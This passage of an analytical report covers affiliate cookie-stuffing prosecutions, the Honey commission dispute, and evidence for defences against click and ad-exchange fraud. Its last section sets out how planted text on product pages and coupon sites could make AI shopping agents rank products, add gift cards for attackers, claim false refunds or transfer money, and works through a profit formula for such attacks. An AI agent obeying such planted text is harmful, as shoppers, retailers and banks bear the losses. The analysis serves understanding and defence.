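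### Lawsuits and sentences

Commission Junction sued the Dunnings' company first, in January 2008, to recover $565,517.84 that it had paid them for one month and that eBay had refused to reimburse. It settled for $25,000. eBay sued Hogan, the Dunnings and their companies on 25 August 2008 under laws against computer misuse, fraud and racketeering. Goldman (2008) wrote in *eBay Cracks Down on Cookie Stuffing* that such lawsuits were extremely rare because merchants usually cancelled any unpaid commissions and wrote off the rest. He hoped eBay would win if the allegations were true, but doubted that any existing law clearly covered the practice. Dunning eventually settled with eBay for an undisclosed sum.

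A federal grand jury indicted both men for wire fraud on 24 June 2010. Hogan pleaded guilty in December 2012 and Dunning in April 2013. In 2014 Hogan received five months in prison and a $25,000 fine, while Dunning received fifteen months, although Hogan had collected about three times as much in commissions. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2014), which asked for 27 months for Dunning, attributes the difference to a "substantial and well-earned" reduction for the defendant in a related case, evidently Hogan. Courts often grant such reductions to defendants who help prosecutors.

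Dunning later claimed in *How eBay can fix their program* that eBay had done the cookie stuffing itself as part of its business strategy. This is hard to reconcile with his guilty plea. Hogan had also said that eBay's staff tolerated rule-breaking and advised him how to avoid trouble. Neither man went to trial, so no jury weighed these claims.

### Software for hire and attempts to measure the fraud

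By 2009 cookie stuffers no longer needed to know how to program. For $450 a month, Christopher Kennedy sold a service called Saucekit that placed the cookies for them (BrandVerity, in *Feds Bust Creater of Popular Cookie Stuffing Software*). One customer earned nearly $10,000 a month in commissions. Federal agents seized Kennedy's servers in late 2009, and he was later sentenced to six months in prison and ordered to pay eBay $407,934. BrandVerity also reported that eBay had sent legal threats to people selling cookie-stuffing software and training, and to forums where the usual opinion was that the practice was legal.

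In *Affiliate Crookies* (2015), Chachra, Savage and Voelker tried to find out how common the fraud was, which court cases can't show. They built a browser extension that recognised affiliate cookies and used it to crawl hundreds of thousands of web domains where they expected to find fraud. The crawler never clicked on a link, so all of the roughly 12,000 affiliate cookies it collected were stuffed. About 61% targeted merchants in the Commission Junction network (by then renamed CJ Affiliate), 24% targeted merchants in the LinkShare network, and only 1.4% targeted Amazon, which ran its own programme.

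The researchers concluded that cookie stuffing was fairly rare in their data. The low count may partly reflect fraudsters who avoided detection, as Hogan and Dunning had done. A count of cookies is also a poor measure of the money involved, since one popular page can affect more shoppers than a thousand obscure ones. Still, fraudsters clearly preferred the networks. A network brings together many merchants' programmes, although an affiliate normally has to be accepted into each one. Fraudsters could get past that check by hiding how they worked. In a LinkShare case in Edelman's index, several people joined the programme of the clothing company Lands' End by describing ordinary websites, then claimed commission on visitors who had mistyped the company's web address.

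Snyder and Kanich, also in 2015, found that the costs and benefits of fraud were spread among all the parties to an affiliate programme. The case against two brothers, Allen and Andrew Chiu, is an example. They noticed that the shopping site FatWallet still gave them cashback on orders that the department store Nordstrom had cancelled, so they placed about $23 million of such orders. Nordstrom paid $1.41 million to FatWallet and $157,303 to the affiliate network, LinkShare. LinkShare credited back about $103,000 and kept the rest. A network that earns a fee on every recorded sale has less reason to look for false ones than the merchant does.

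### Honey and credit at the checkout

Honey, a browser extension owned by PayPal, looks for coupon codes when a shopper is about to pay. In December 2024 MegaLag, a YouTuber who investigates technology companies, accused it of taking commissions that belonged to other people. A *Class Action Complaint* (2025) that creators filed against another coupon company, RetailMeNot, recounts the accusation. Creators who recommend products in videos and posts depend on affiliate cookies, like the blogger in the vacuum example. They alleged that when a shopper clicked on Honey's offer at the checkout, Honey replaced the creator's cookie with its own. Honey would then collect the $12.50, although the shopper had already put the vacuum in the basket.

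PayPal answered that Honey followed the industry's rules, including last-click attribution, and that it helped merchants by making shoppers less likely to abandon their baskets. The first argument is strong, because last-click attribution depends only on which cookie came last. The second could be true of some sales, since a discount can persuade a hesitant shopper to pay, but it is much weaker where Honey found no working coupon or where the shopper would have paid full price.

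A tool like this can take the credit for a sale without deceiving the shopper. The shopper installed it, sees it appear and clicks on it in the hope of a discount. The price doesn't rise, and may fall. The shopper never sees the commission, which the merchant pays to an affiliate, so only the creator and perhaps the merchant have a reason to complain. Hogan and Dunning claimed commission when the shopper had done nothing that could count as a referral, and eBay's rules forbade what they did. Honey does get a real click, and the dispute is over whether that click justifies the commission. An AI agent that completes a purchase is in the same position at the checkout and could claim commission in the same way.

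The eBay convictions are therefore of little help in judging Honey. In January 2026, more than a year after the case against PayPal began in California, the creators filed a *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026) and demanded a jury trial. The two sides were still arguing over how the creators should state their claims.

### The four milestones

Affiliate marketing reached large numbers of website owners in 1996, when Amazon launched its Associates programme. Cookie stuffing began in 2004 or earlier. The defendants in the eBay case pointed to data from April 2004, and eBay said that the schemes had lasted at least three years by June 2007.

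It is harder to date when a cookie stuffer first took $1 million, because the courts never established that one had. If the fraudulent share agreed in Dunning's case, 4% to 8%, also applied to Hogan's $28 million, Hogan made between $1.1 million and $2.2 million from fraud. His share could have been much higher, so he probably passed $1 million in 2006 or 2007. The first affiliate fraud of any kind in the court records with a loss above $1 million is the Chiu brothers' scheme, which prosecutors charged in March 2012. The brothers received only part of what Nordstrom lost.

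| Milestone | Date for cookie stuffing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment rule launched at scale | 1996 | Launch of Amazon Associates |
| 2. First documented profitable abuse | 2004 | Both sides' statements in the eBay lawsuit |
| 3. First organised operation or service for sale | 2005 (service for sale by 2009) | The Dunnings' company and its paid insider; Saucekit |
| 4. First operation shown to have taken over $1 million | probably 2006 or 2007, but not proven | Hogan's commissions |
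| Charges that made the largest case public | June 2010 | Indictments of Hogan and Dunning |

Cookie stuffing took about ten years to get from the payment rule to its probable first million, as long as click fraud took counting from 1998. Most of that time passed before anyone documented abuse. The first million came two or three years after the first documented abuse for cookie stuffing, about three years after for exchange fraud and about four years after for click fraud.

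## Defences that reduced the older frauds

Advertisers, platforms and police have tried seven main defences against the three older frauds. It is hard to judge how well they worked, because a count of detected fraud leaves out whatever the defence missed. The count can also fall when fraudsters learn to avoid detection.

### Click filtering

Search companies check their own records and don't charge advertisers for clicks that look false. The fullest outside description of such a system is in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* by Tuzhilin, a New York University professor who inspected Google's filtering in 2006 for a court case over click fraud. Google first removed its employees' test clicks and unreadable records. Automatic filters then applied simple rules soon after each click. For instance, if people normally clicked on an advertisement four times a week, a rule might reject the clicks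 of someone who clicked 100 times. Slower software looked for subtler patterns, and staff investigated suspicious cases by hand. When Google expelled a site owner, it credited advertisers for every click on that site over a certain period, including genuine clicks.

The only question in the court case was whether Google's efforts were "reasonable", and Tuzhilin concluded that they were. He found no conclusive evidence that they removed most false clicks. A click is false if the person who made it had no interest in the advertiser, and click records don't show that. Google therefore relied on indirect evidence. When it tested one new filter, for example, older filters had already caught 97% to 98% of the clicks that the new one rejected. This could mean that few false clicks remained, or that the old and new filters missed the same ones.

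Google's *Invalid clicks* (2007) reports that the company discarded less than 10% of all clicks and refunded fewer than 0.02% after advertisers complained. The first figure includes harmless clicks, and one attack can inflate it. If somebody aimed $1 million worth of clicks at an advertiser with a budget of $10 a day, the rate would jump even though the filters had protected the advertiser. The second figure is an incomplete measure of harm because it covers only clicks that an advertiser noticed and Google then agreed were false. A well-disguised botnet would barely affect either figure.

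Google also cited an estimate by the auditing firm Fair Isaac, which put click fraud at 10% to 15% on other websites that carried Google's advertisements and at less than 1% beside search results. In an interview quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2007), a Google manager said this implied 5% to 7% overall, and that the company was already discarding up to 10% of clicks. The comparison is reassuring only if Google was discarding the same clicks that Fair Isaac had counted.

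A better test came in 2012 from Dave, Guha and Zhang, in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*. They bought advertisements from ten networks and sent some of the people who clicked to an extra page, where visitors had to wait five seconds or click again before they reached the advertiser's site. They expected uninterested visitors to be more likely to give up there. They then compared how many visitors showed interest, which they usually defined as staying on the site for five seconds and moving the mouse:

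share of direct clicks that are genuine = (interested share of all direct visitors) ÷ (interested share of genuine visitors who got past the extra page)

If 6% of direct visitors show interest, compared with 10% of the genuine visitors who got past the extra page, then 60% (6 ÷ 10) of the direct clicks are genuine and 40% are false. The researchers also ran advertisements made of random words to work out how many visitors past the extra page were genuine. Hardly anybody would click on these advertisements deliberately, so the researchers used the clicks they attracted to estimate how many false ones to subtract.

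For search advertisements on Google and Microsoft's Bing, the results roughly matched the share of clicks the networks had charged for. The results for mobile advertising were much worse. One network charged for over a third of clicks, although more than 95% of the visitors left within a second. On another, the random words attracted clicks at almost the same rate as the real advertisement. The mobile samples were small, and two of the three researchers did the work at Microsoft, which sells advertising. But the researchers had no access to the networks' internal data, so the agreement on search is the best evidence that filtering works for search advertisements.

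The difference between search and mobile may also reflect fraud moving from one to the other. Google hoped to make fraud on its own network so unrewarding that fraudsters would look for what Tuzhilin called "weaker links", and six years later the mobile networks fitted that description. *ViceROI*, a later paper by Dave, Guha and Zhang, proposed looking for accounts with unusually high returns. Click fraud has to pay better than honest business to attract anybody, so fraudsters can disguise their clicks more easily than they can give up those returns.

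### Refunds and the platform's own interest

The case that Tuzhilin worked on began in early 2005, when the shop Lane's Gifts and Collectibles sued Google and other companies over charges for false clicks. In July 2006 a judge in Arkansas approved a $90 million settlement. JURIST's *Judge approves $90M settlement in Google ‘click fraud’ lawsuit* (2006) reports that advertisers received $4.50 in credits for every $1,000 they had spent over four and a half years, and the lawyers shared $30 million in cash. *Green Lights For Google's Click Fraud Settlement* (Boulton, 2006) notes that advertisers could use the credits to buy more advertising from Google. A vacuum maker that had spent $100 a day for a year would have received about $164, enough for 82 clicks at $2 each.

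Some advertisers objected that the settlement wouldn't cover their losses, but the judge called it "fair, reasonable and adequate", Out-Law reported. The credits came to 0.45% of spending, but the two sides negotiated that figure, so it is weak evidence of how common false clicks were. The search engine Ask.com resolved six years of similar claims for less than $300,000, according to its law firm, Fenwick, in *Lane's Gifts and Collectibles, et al. v. Ask.com, et al*. Neither settlement recovered any money from fraudsters.

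A search company earns money from every false click it charges for. Google said that each percentage point of clicks it discarded was worth more than $100 million a year. Its handling of double-clicks suggests that the prospect of losing revenue can delay a fix. Until March 2005, Google charged the advertiser twice when somebody double-clicked on an advertisement out of habit, although the second click was easy to detect and worthless to the advertiser. Google's managers discussed the cost before they ended the practice, since shareholders would notice the drop in revenue. Tuzhilin couldn't see why the change had taken so long. Apart from this and one minor case, he found that engineers set the filters without interference from the business side.

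He also argued that Google would lose far more if advertisers stopped trusting it than it could earn from false clicks. This is a good argument, but it depends on advertisers finding out about the false clicks. Google kept its rules secret to stop fraudsters from exploiting them, which also prevented advertisers from checking why they had paid for a particular click. A platform in this position has a strong reason to stop fraud that its customers notice, but much less reason to look for the rest.

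### Paying for sales instead of clicks

Advertisers can also pay for something harder to fake. *Online Advertising Fraud* explains that if they pay by the view, even a program that copies web pages can produce views they are charged for. Clicks are a little harder to fake, and purchases are much harder because somebody has to spend money. If the vacuum maker paid a 5% commission on sales instead of $2 a click, fifty clicks from a botnet would cost it nothing rather than $100.

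In 2006, according to press reports, Google was testing payment by action, and some analysts expected it to attract less fraud. Tuzhilin thought they had little evidence for this, and pointed out that a fraudster could fake actions short of a purchase, such as putting a product in a basket. By then Hogan and Dunning were already collecting commissions on real eBay purchases, so payment by action had given fraudsters a reason to claim credit for existing customers instead of inventing fake ones.

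A compromise is to keep paying by the click but pay less for clicks that rarely lead to sales, as one network did with the traffic sellers who relied on ZeroAccess. This reduces a fraudster's income without anybody having to prove fraud. It works slowly, though, because most purchases happen long after the click, which is one reason Google's filters did not use sales data. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much either pricing method reduced fraud overall.

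### Public lists of authorised sellers

Methbot could sell space on the *New York Times* because buyers could not check who was entitled to sell it. In May 2017, five months after White Ops exposed the operation, the IAB Tech Lab, an advertising trade body, introduced a standard called ads.txt. A website owner posts a public file that lists the companies allowed to sell its advertising space, with an account number for each. If an unlisted company offers space on that site, the buyer's software should refuse it. In a companion file, sellers.json, each exchange lists the accounts it pays.

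Website owners adopted ads.txt quickly. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, by Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, checked the 100,000 most popular websites from January 2018 to April 2019. By the end, 62% of those that sold advertising space by auction had an ads.txt file. Among sites with a file, the share on which the researchers saw only authorised sales rose from 46% to 77% in a year. Google had given owners a strong incentive by announcing that, by December 2018, buyers on its exchange would purchase only authorised space by default.

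The researchers could not measure the effect on fraud itself. To test it, they tried to sell advertising space on their own website, but the exchanges they contacted wanted sites with millions of visitors a month. They mention a claim by Pixalate, which sells fraud detection, that ads.txt had cut advertising fraud by 10%. Their own data can't confirm this, and 3ve was still running 17 months after ads.txt launched.

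The lists also had gaps. Only 59% of the sites whose advertisements passed through Google's exchange had a file, so buyers there still bought some space they couldn't check. Digiday reported that some honest owners misspelt the names of their sellers, so buyers who relied on the files unintentionally passed over their sites.

Such mistakes make it hard for a buyer to be strict. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, compared 251 misinformation websites with 251 other sites of similar popularity. The files of 83% of the misinformation sites contained account numbers that the exchange didn't recognise, but so did the files of 65% of the others. A buyer who refused every site with this error would also lose most of the ordinary ones.

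The same researchers described a way around the lists that the industry calls dark pooling. An exchange approves a respectable publisher and gives it an account number. The publisher, or a middleman, then lets unrelated websites use that number in return for a share of the income. The account is real, so it passes the basic checks. A fraudster can't just copy the number, because the exchange would pay the account's rightful owner. He needs a partner whom an exchange has already approved. Vekaria and colleagues counted 79,000 account numbers that appeared in the files of more than one website. Many were probably legitimate, because sites with the same owner may share an account. But advertising data from the misinformation sites confirmed that those sites were using 297 shared accounts on 38 exchanges.

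Even when a file is correct, the buyer still has to trust the companies it lists. An authorised reseller may have obtained the ad space from someone who had no right to sell it, as *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020) points out. To address this, the IAB Tech Lab has proposed that publishers sign each offer cryptographically. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) adds that the files work only if all buyers and sellers respect them, and *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) finds that weak enforcement makes them inadequate on their own. The files also do not stop fake visits to genuine sites. The operators of SlopAds sent phones to game and news sites they owned, and they could have published accurate files for those sites.

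### Certification and traffic audits

The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, worked with White Ops to estimate how much bots cost advertisers worldwide. Their first study, in 2014, forecast losses of $6.3 billion for 2015. The estimate rose to $7.2 billion for 2016, then fell to $6.5 billion for 2017 and $5.8 billion for 2019, although advertisers were spending more each year.

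White Ops sold bot detection, and its estimate for Methbot was at least 34 times too high. Errors of that size matter less for the trend if the method stays the same, so the estimated fall of 19% from 2016 to 2019 may be real. But the estimates would also fall if bots had become better at imitating people, because auditors would find fewer of them.

Another industry body, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), certifies companies that follow its rules against fraud. In its benchmark studies, 1.48% of the traffic handled by certified companies was invalid in 2017, and 1.41% in 2019. TAG presented these figures as reductions of 83% and 88% from the rate elsewhere, but the claimed reduction grew mainly because the rate elsewhere rose from 8.83% to 11.41%. Companies that seek certification are also likely to be more careful to begin with. TAG had an interest in the result, as did the detection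 companies that supplied the measurements.

In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that investigates advertising for paying clients, reported that leading verification firms had let advertisements reach bots, including ordinary web crawlers that identified themselves. DoubleVerify, one of the firms, replied that it removed such views before advertisers paid for them, and later sued Adalytics. If DoubleVerify is right, its clients may have lost little money to these crawlers. But a check that misses a bot that identifies itself is unlikely to stop a disguised one, and industry figures like TAG's depend on such checks.

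### Arrests and server seizures

When the FBI and its industry partners shut down 3ve in autumn 2018, the operation's bid requests fell from billions a day to almost none within 18 hours, according to Google and White Ops. No other defence had such a rapid effect. However, both companies had helped to plan the shutdown, and they could count only the traffic they recognised as 3ve's. They would have missed traffic from anyone who restarted the business with new machines and accounts.

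In the better measured case of ZeroAccess, fraudulent clicks recovered after Microsoft tried to shut the operation down, because the operators were still free. Police arrested some of the men charged over Methbot and 3ve, and neither operation is known to have returned. This suggests that the effect of arrests lasts longer than that of seizures alone, though the comparison covers very few cases.

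Nobody seems to have measured exchange fraud as a whole before and after the arrests. The trade body's loss estimates fell by 11% between 2017 and 2019, but ads.txt spread over the same two years and could account for some of the fall. By 2025 other groups, such as those behind BADBOX 2.0, were committing this kind of fraud.

### Supervision of affiliates

Some merchants have their own marketing staff supervise affiliates, while others hire outside specialists. Edelman and Brandi compared the two arrangements by looking at which merchants still had dishonest affiliates in their programmes. The specialists were better at excluding affiliates who clearly broke the rules, for example by cookie stuffing, while in-house staff were better at excluding those whose practices were borderline but still cost the merchant money.

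The paper's explanation is that specialists have more experience but weaker incentives. Merchants often pay outside managers according to the programme's sales, so a manager who removes a productive affiliate may lose income. Managers still have a reason to remove flagrant cheats, who endanger their reputation, but they have less reason to remove borderline affiliates, who mostly bring in fees. Edelman's work advising companies on advertising fraud is a possible conflict of interest, though the findings don't clearly favour either arrangement. A more serious weakness is that the merchants chose their own form of supervision, so those that hired specialists may have differed in other ways, such as programme size.

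Chachra and colleagues found far fewer stuffed cookies for Amazon's own programme than for the big affiliate networks. In-house supervision may have helped, but each network also had many more merchants to target. As open cookie stuffing became riskier, affiliates had more reason to use borderline methods, such as a browser extension that claims the last click at the checkout. Outside managers were least effective against affiliates who used such methods.

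### Cutting off card payments

The best evidence for any defence comes from another trade, the sale of pills, counterfeit watches and pirated software through spam email. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but to accept cards it needed a bank willing to collect payments through Visa or Mastercard, and finding a new bank could take weeks.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for where the spam trade was easiest to disrupt. They collected three months of spam, followed the links to the shops, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software advertised in the spam. One bank in Azerbaijan processed over 60% of the researchers' purchases.

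Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that one bank's parent company soon stopped serving the customer behind the payments. It also warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and that much spam didn't sell goods directly. The researchers suggested blocking payments on the buyers' side too. Most customers had American cards, so Visa and Mastercard could refuse to send money to the banks that spammers used. Discover's *How to stop spammers* notes that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling payments.

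A follow-up study by McCoy and colleagues, *Priceless* (2012), examined what happened after owners of some of the copied brands began to act. An investigator for the brand would buy something from a shop, identify the bank from the card payment and complain to the card network, which would then press the bank to close the shop's account. The researchers used their own purchases and messages from the sellers' private forums to conclude that reliable card processing was scarce and that the trade was vulnerable to persistent complaints from brand owners. One seller wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some shops tried to identify and reject test buyers, but lost real customers as a result. Others kept looking for new banks, so the pressure worked only while the complaints continued.

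This evidence is strong because the researchers had no detection product to sell and the sellers described their own losses. It doesn't transfer directly to click fraud or cookie stuffing, in which the money comes from an advertising company or a merchant, not from shoppers' cards. The nearest equivalent is for the advertising company to close the account that it pays, but an account is a choke point only if it is hard to replace, and fraudsters could replace these easily. Tuzhilin found that expelled site owners came back under false names, and the operators of 3ve had more than 60,000 seller accounts.

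### Ranking the evidence

This section ranks the defences by the strength of the evidence that each one reduced fraud. A defence may rank low because nobody has measured its effect properly, even if the effect was large.

| Rank | Defence | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting off card payments | Test purchases and sellers' own messages | Tested only on shops advertised by spam |
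| 2 | Arrests and server seizures | Traffic records from before and after | Unclear how long the effect on total fraud lasted |
| 3 | Click filtering | Outside test of ten networks | Convincing only for search advertisements |
| 4 | Supervision of affiliates | Comparison of merchants | Merchants chose their own arrangement |
| 5 | Public lists of authorised sellers | Independent counts of adoption and compliance | No measurement of fraud |
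| 6 | Paying for sales | Lower payments for ZeroAccess traffic | Fraudsters moved to claiming real sales |
| 7 | Certification and traffic audits | Industry figures | Detection sellers supplied the figures |

The order of second and third place is debatable. A seizure has a more dramatic effect, but filtering works every day, including against fraudsters the police will never identify. Paying for sales may also deserve a higher place than the evidence for it supports, because botnets could produce false clicks by the million and this payment method made those clicks worthless.

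## How a manipulated agent can be turned into money

An attacker who manipulates an agent still needs a way to make money from it. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), a proposal for a safer kind of browsing agent, distinguishes two attacker goals. In outcome manipulation, the agent carries on with the user's task but reaches a different result, such as buying a copy of a well-known watch from a less reputable brand. In control-flow hijacking, the agent abandons the task and might, for instance, sign in to the user's bank and send the attacker money. Hijacking can bring in more money, but outcome manipulation gives the user much less reason to complain, because they still receive a plausible watch.

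The table lists the main payout routes. The delays are estimates based on how each payment works, because nobody has published enough real cases to measure them.

| Payout route | Who loses | Who notices, and how soon | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful seller's product ranked higher | Shopper, rival sellers | Often nobody | Only if the shopper returns the product |
| Fake shop | Shopper at first, then often a bank | Shopper, when nothing arrives (days or weeks) | Usually, through a card dispute |
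| Counterfeit product | Shopper, owner of the copied brand | Shopper on delivery, or never | Usually, if the shopper can show it is a fake |
| Payment the user never asked for | Shopper, bank or shop | Shopper, from an alert or statement (minutes to a month) | Uncertain, because the shopper authorised the agent |
| Affiliate commission | Shop or another affiliate | Shop, by analysing its records (months) | Yes, until the shop pays it out |
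| Agent visits sold as human views | Advertiser | Company that checks traffic (days to months) | Partly, through credits |
| Stolen card or account data | Bank or shop | Bank or shopper (hours to weeks) | Usually |
| Gift card added to an order | Shop | Shopper, from the statement (up to a month) | The charge yes, a spent gift card no |
| Refund without a return | Shop | Shop, when it checks its stock (days or weeks) | Rarely |

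### Selling more of a real product

A lawful seller already has a way to collect the money. If planted text moves a company's vacuum to the top of an agent's list, the company is paid through its usual account, delivers a working vacuum and keeps its normal margin. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, including one in which instructions in product descriptions influence how the agent ranks products.

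A seller can gain considerably from manipulating a shopping agent. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, describes an agent that chose an Under Armour shirt for $49.99 after seeing another for $13.71. Attacks of this type generally pushed agents towards products two to three times as expensive. But the experimenters placed persuasive text in both the search results and the product pages, and an ordinary seller controls only its own listings.

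*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark that sorts attacks on shopping agents by victim, calls one outcome "stealthy parasitism". The term suits this route well because the shopper gets a shirt, the shop sees a normal order, and the bank sees a normal payment. Only a rival seller has much reason to investigate, and it would first have to work out why its sales had fallen.

### Fake shops and stolen cards

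A fake shop can keep the full price of a sale instead of just a profit margin. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns of counterfeit shops designed to deceive agents, with prices far below the market rate and pages that pass automated security checks. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that scammers were using AI to copy real shops and that agents often couldn't tell the copies from the originals.

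When the vacuum doesn't arrive, the shopper can dispute the charge. The shopper's bank then takes the money back from the bank that processes the shop's card payments, which tries to recover it from the shop. If the fraudster has already emptied the shop's account, the processing bank takes the loss. It can protect itself by holding back a new shop's income for a few weeks, so a fake shop has to stay open that long before the fraudster can collect anything.

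The shop can also reuse the card details. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reported that a coalition of global banks was worried about agents exposing card details. A service such as ChatGPT Wallet reduces the danger by giving the shop a substitute card number, provided that the number won't work elsewhere. Visa also promises that cardholders won't have to pay for unauthorised charges.

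A stolen bank login is worth much less than the balance of the account, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud (Herley, 2016, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*). Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive a stolen transfer and send the money on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does. Herley cites reports that stolen logins sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

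### Gift cards and refunds

Gift cards let a thief do without a mule. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two hypothetical frauds against retailers. It wrote the scenarios with help from language models, so they illustrate what might happen and are not evidence that it has.

In the gift-card scenario, a shopping agent looks for discounts on a coupon site that an attacker controls. Text on the site makes the agent add a $100 digital gift card to the order, to be sent to the attacker. The shopper approves the total without seeing a list of items and later finds the charge on a bank statement. The shopper's bank then reverses the payment at the retailer's expense, but by then the attacker has probably spent the gift card.

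This fraud depends on a badly designed approval screen. ChatGPT Wallet shows the items as well as the total. Even without a list of items, adding $100 to the average agent order of $218 would raise the total by 46%, which most people would probably notice. The fraud would be easier with a smaller sum or an agent that has permission to buy without asking.

In the refund scenario, the attacker lists a cheap item on a marketplace, and text on its product page leads the buyer's agent to claim a refund without sending anything back. Palo Alto Networks imagines criminals making 10,000 such claims in an hour. The weak point is the retailer's refund system, since an agent can only ask for a refund. If the system pays without proof of return, a dishonest customer can exploit it without any planted text.

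Retailers' own AI systems may be a more realistic target. *Smash and Grab at Scale* (Gomez, 2026), an article for the internet security company Akamai, describes attackers who try one input after another until a shop's chatbot breaks the shop's rules. An agent that can grant refunds would be worth attacking this way.

### Disputing an agent's purchase

If an agent makes a payment its user never requested, the user may find it hard to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person who borrows your credit card and buys the wrong thing. The article relies mainly on Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag and has an interest in stricter checks, but banks and lawyers are also unsure of the rules.

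In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers can lose through many types of unauthorised payment. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, concluded in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* that it is unclear how such rules apply to agents. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for dispute.

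Digital signatures may leave the shopper worse off. In Google's protocol, a signed "mandate" records what the user agreed to buy. *Whispers of Wealth* points out that planted text influences the agent before the mandate is signed, so an unwanted purchase can still carry a valid signature. In a dispute, the seller could cite that signature as proof of consent.

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises future protection against charges caused by a registered agent's error, if the agent has sent the company a verified record of what the customer wanted. By 12 November 2026, Kiplinger was describing this protection as available and the only one of its kind. It isn't clear whether "error" would cover the actions of a manipulated agent.

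Specialists also disagree about who should pay for the losses. In a survey of fraud and risk managers quoted by Digital Transactions, 39% said the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warned that British payment companies could face significant losses because agents can authorise many payments very quickly. Until somebody settles the question, some victims will get nothing back, and the attacker will keep more of the money.

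### Commission on an agent's purchase

An affiliate could plant a favourable review with a referral link and collect a commission when an agent follows the link and buys. A 5% commission on an average agent order would be $10.90. The shop might be content because the review brought in a sale, but the affiliate would still be cheating the shopper if the review contained false claims.

Cookie stuffing would also work if the agent uses a browser that stores cookies. It could be harder to detect than it was at eBay, where the delay between cookie and purchase exposed the fraud. An agent that picks up a stuffed cookie while comparing vacuums might buy within minutes, much like a customer whom an affiliate really referred. Orders placed through a checkout protocol may not involve a cookie, but most agent orders now go through stores' own pages.

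### Agent visits as a cover for advertising fraud

Advertisers want to reach people, but agents also load and click on advertisements. DoubleVerify found that AI bots accounted for up to 15% of clicks on advertising without traffic checks. In some tests it mentions, a click was ten times as likely to come from an AI bot as from a person, which would put the bots' share at 91%. The share evidently depends heavily on where the company looks. DoubleVerify classifies these clicks as invalid traffic, which advertisers should leave out of their results, though it doesn't consider all the bots fraudulent.

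A dishonest website owner could count agents as human visitors and charge advertisers for the advertisements the agents load. Agents that operate a normal browser do load advertisements, but *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) notes that some agents fetch a page's code without displaying it, so the advertisements may never appear.

A fraudster could also pass off ordinary bots as shopping agents. An opinion piece in AdExchanger reasonably argues that a visit from a consumer's agent can be valuable to an advertiser, because the agent helps decide which brands the consumer considers. But if advertisers start paying for such visits, a bot will no longer need to imitate a person, as Methbot did with simulated mouse movements.

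Advertisers would then have to distinguish real agents from fake ones. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* reports that DoubleVerify separates "declared" agents, such as ChatGPT and Claude, from undeclared bots that may be malicious. That distinction helps only if malicious bots can't forge a declaration. Existing checks also miss bots that should be easier to catch. Adalytics found that a tool from the verification company IAS appeared to classify openly declared bots as valid human traffic 17% of the time.

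There is little evidence of how much money this cover already brings in. DoubleVerify's *Meet the DV Fraud Lab's New "Special Agents"* (2026) counted 34% more variants of bot schemes in July 2026 than a year earlier and attributed the rise to agentic AI. But one group can produce dozens of variants, and some may earn nothing.

### The profit formula

A simple formula shows which of these routes might pay:

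profit = N × (s × q × v × (1 − k) − c) − F

N is the number of agent visits per month, s is the attack success rate, and q is the share of successful attacks that pass the payment checks. The take per success is v, and the attacker loses a share k of it to refunds and seizures. Each visit costs c, and F is the fixed monthly cost.

Suppose F is $150, the monthly price of some tools already on sale. The other inputs are assumptions: s = 2%, q = 50%, k = 10% and c = $0.01. If v is $3, as in one scam already aimed at agents, each visit brings in an average of 2.7 cents and costs 1 cent:

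150 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.9 − 0.01) = 150 ÷ 0.017 ≈ 8,824 visits

If v is $100, the value of the gift card in the Unit 42 scenario, the attacker breaks even after about 169 visits. If v is less than $1.11, the attacker loses money on every visit.

| Success rate and payment checks | Break-even visits, v = $3 | Break-even visits, v = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2%, q = 50% | 8,824 | 169 |
| s = 1%, q = 50% | 42,858 | 341 |
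| s = 2%, q = 25% | 42,858 | 341 |
| s = 0.5%, q = 50% | never | 698 |
| s = 2%, q = 10% | never | 883 |
| s = 2%, q = 100% | 3,410 | 84 |
| s = 20%, q = 50% | 577 | 17 |

Halving the success rate, s, has the same effect as halving q, because the formula multiplies them. A payment company that halves q therefore hurts an attacker as much as a defense that halves s, and it doesn't need to know how the agent was fooled. An attacker who wants to improve has more to gain from raising s, because getting past every payment check would only double q, while s could increase tenfold or more. Some measured success rates are already far above 2%.

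The calculation's weakest assumption is that s, q and k are the same for $3 and $100 payments. A bank or shopper will probably check the larger charge more carefully. If only 5% of the $100 payments passed the checks and the attacker then lost 80% of the money, breaking even would take 15,000 visits, more than in the $3 case.

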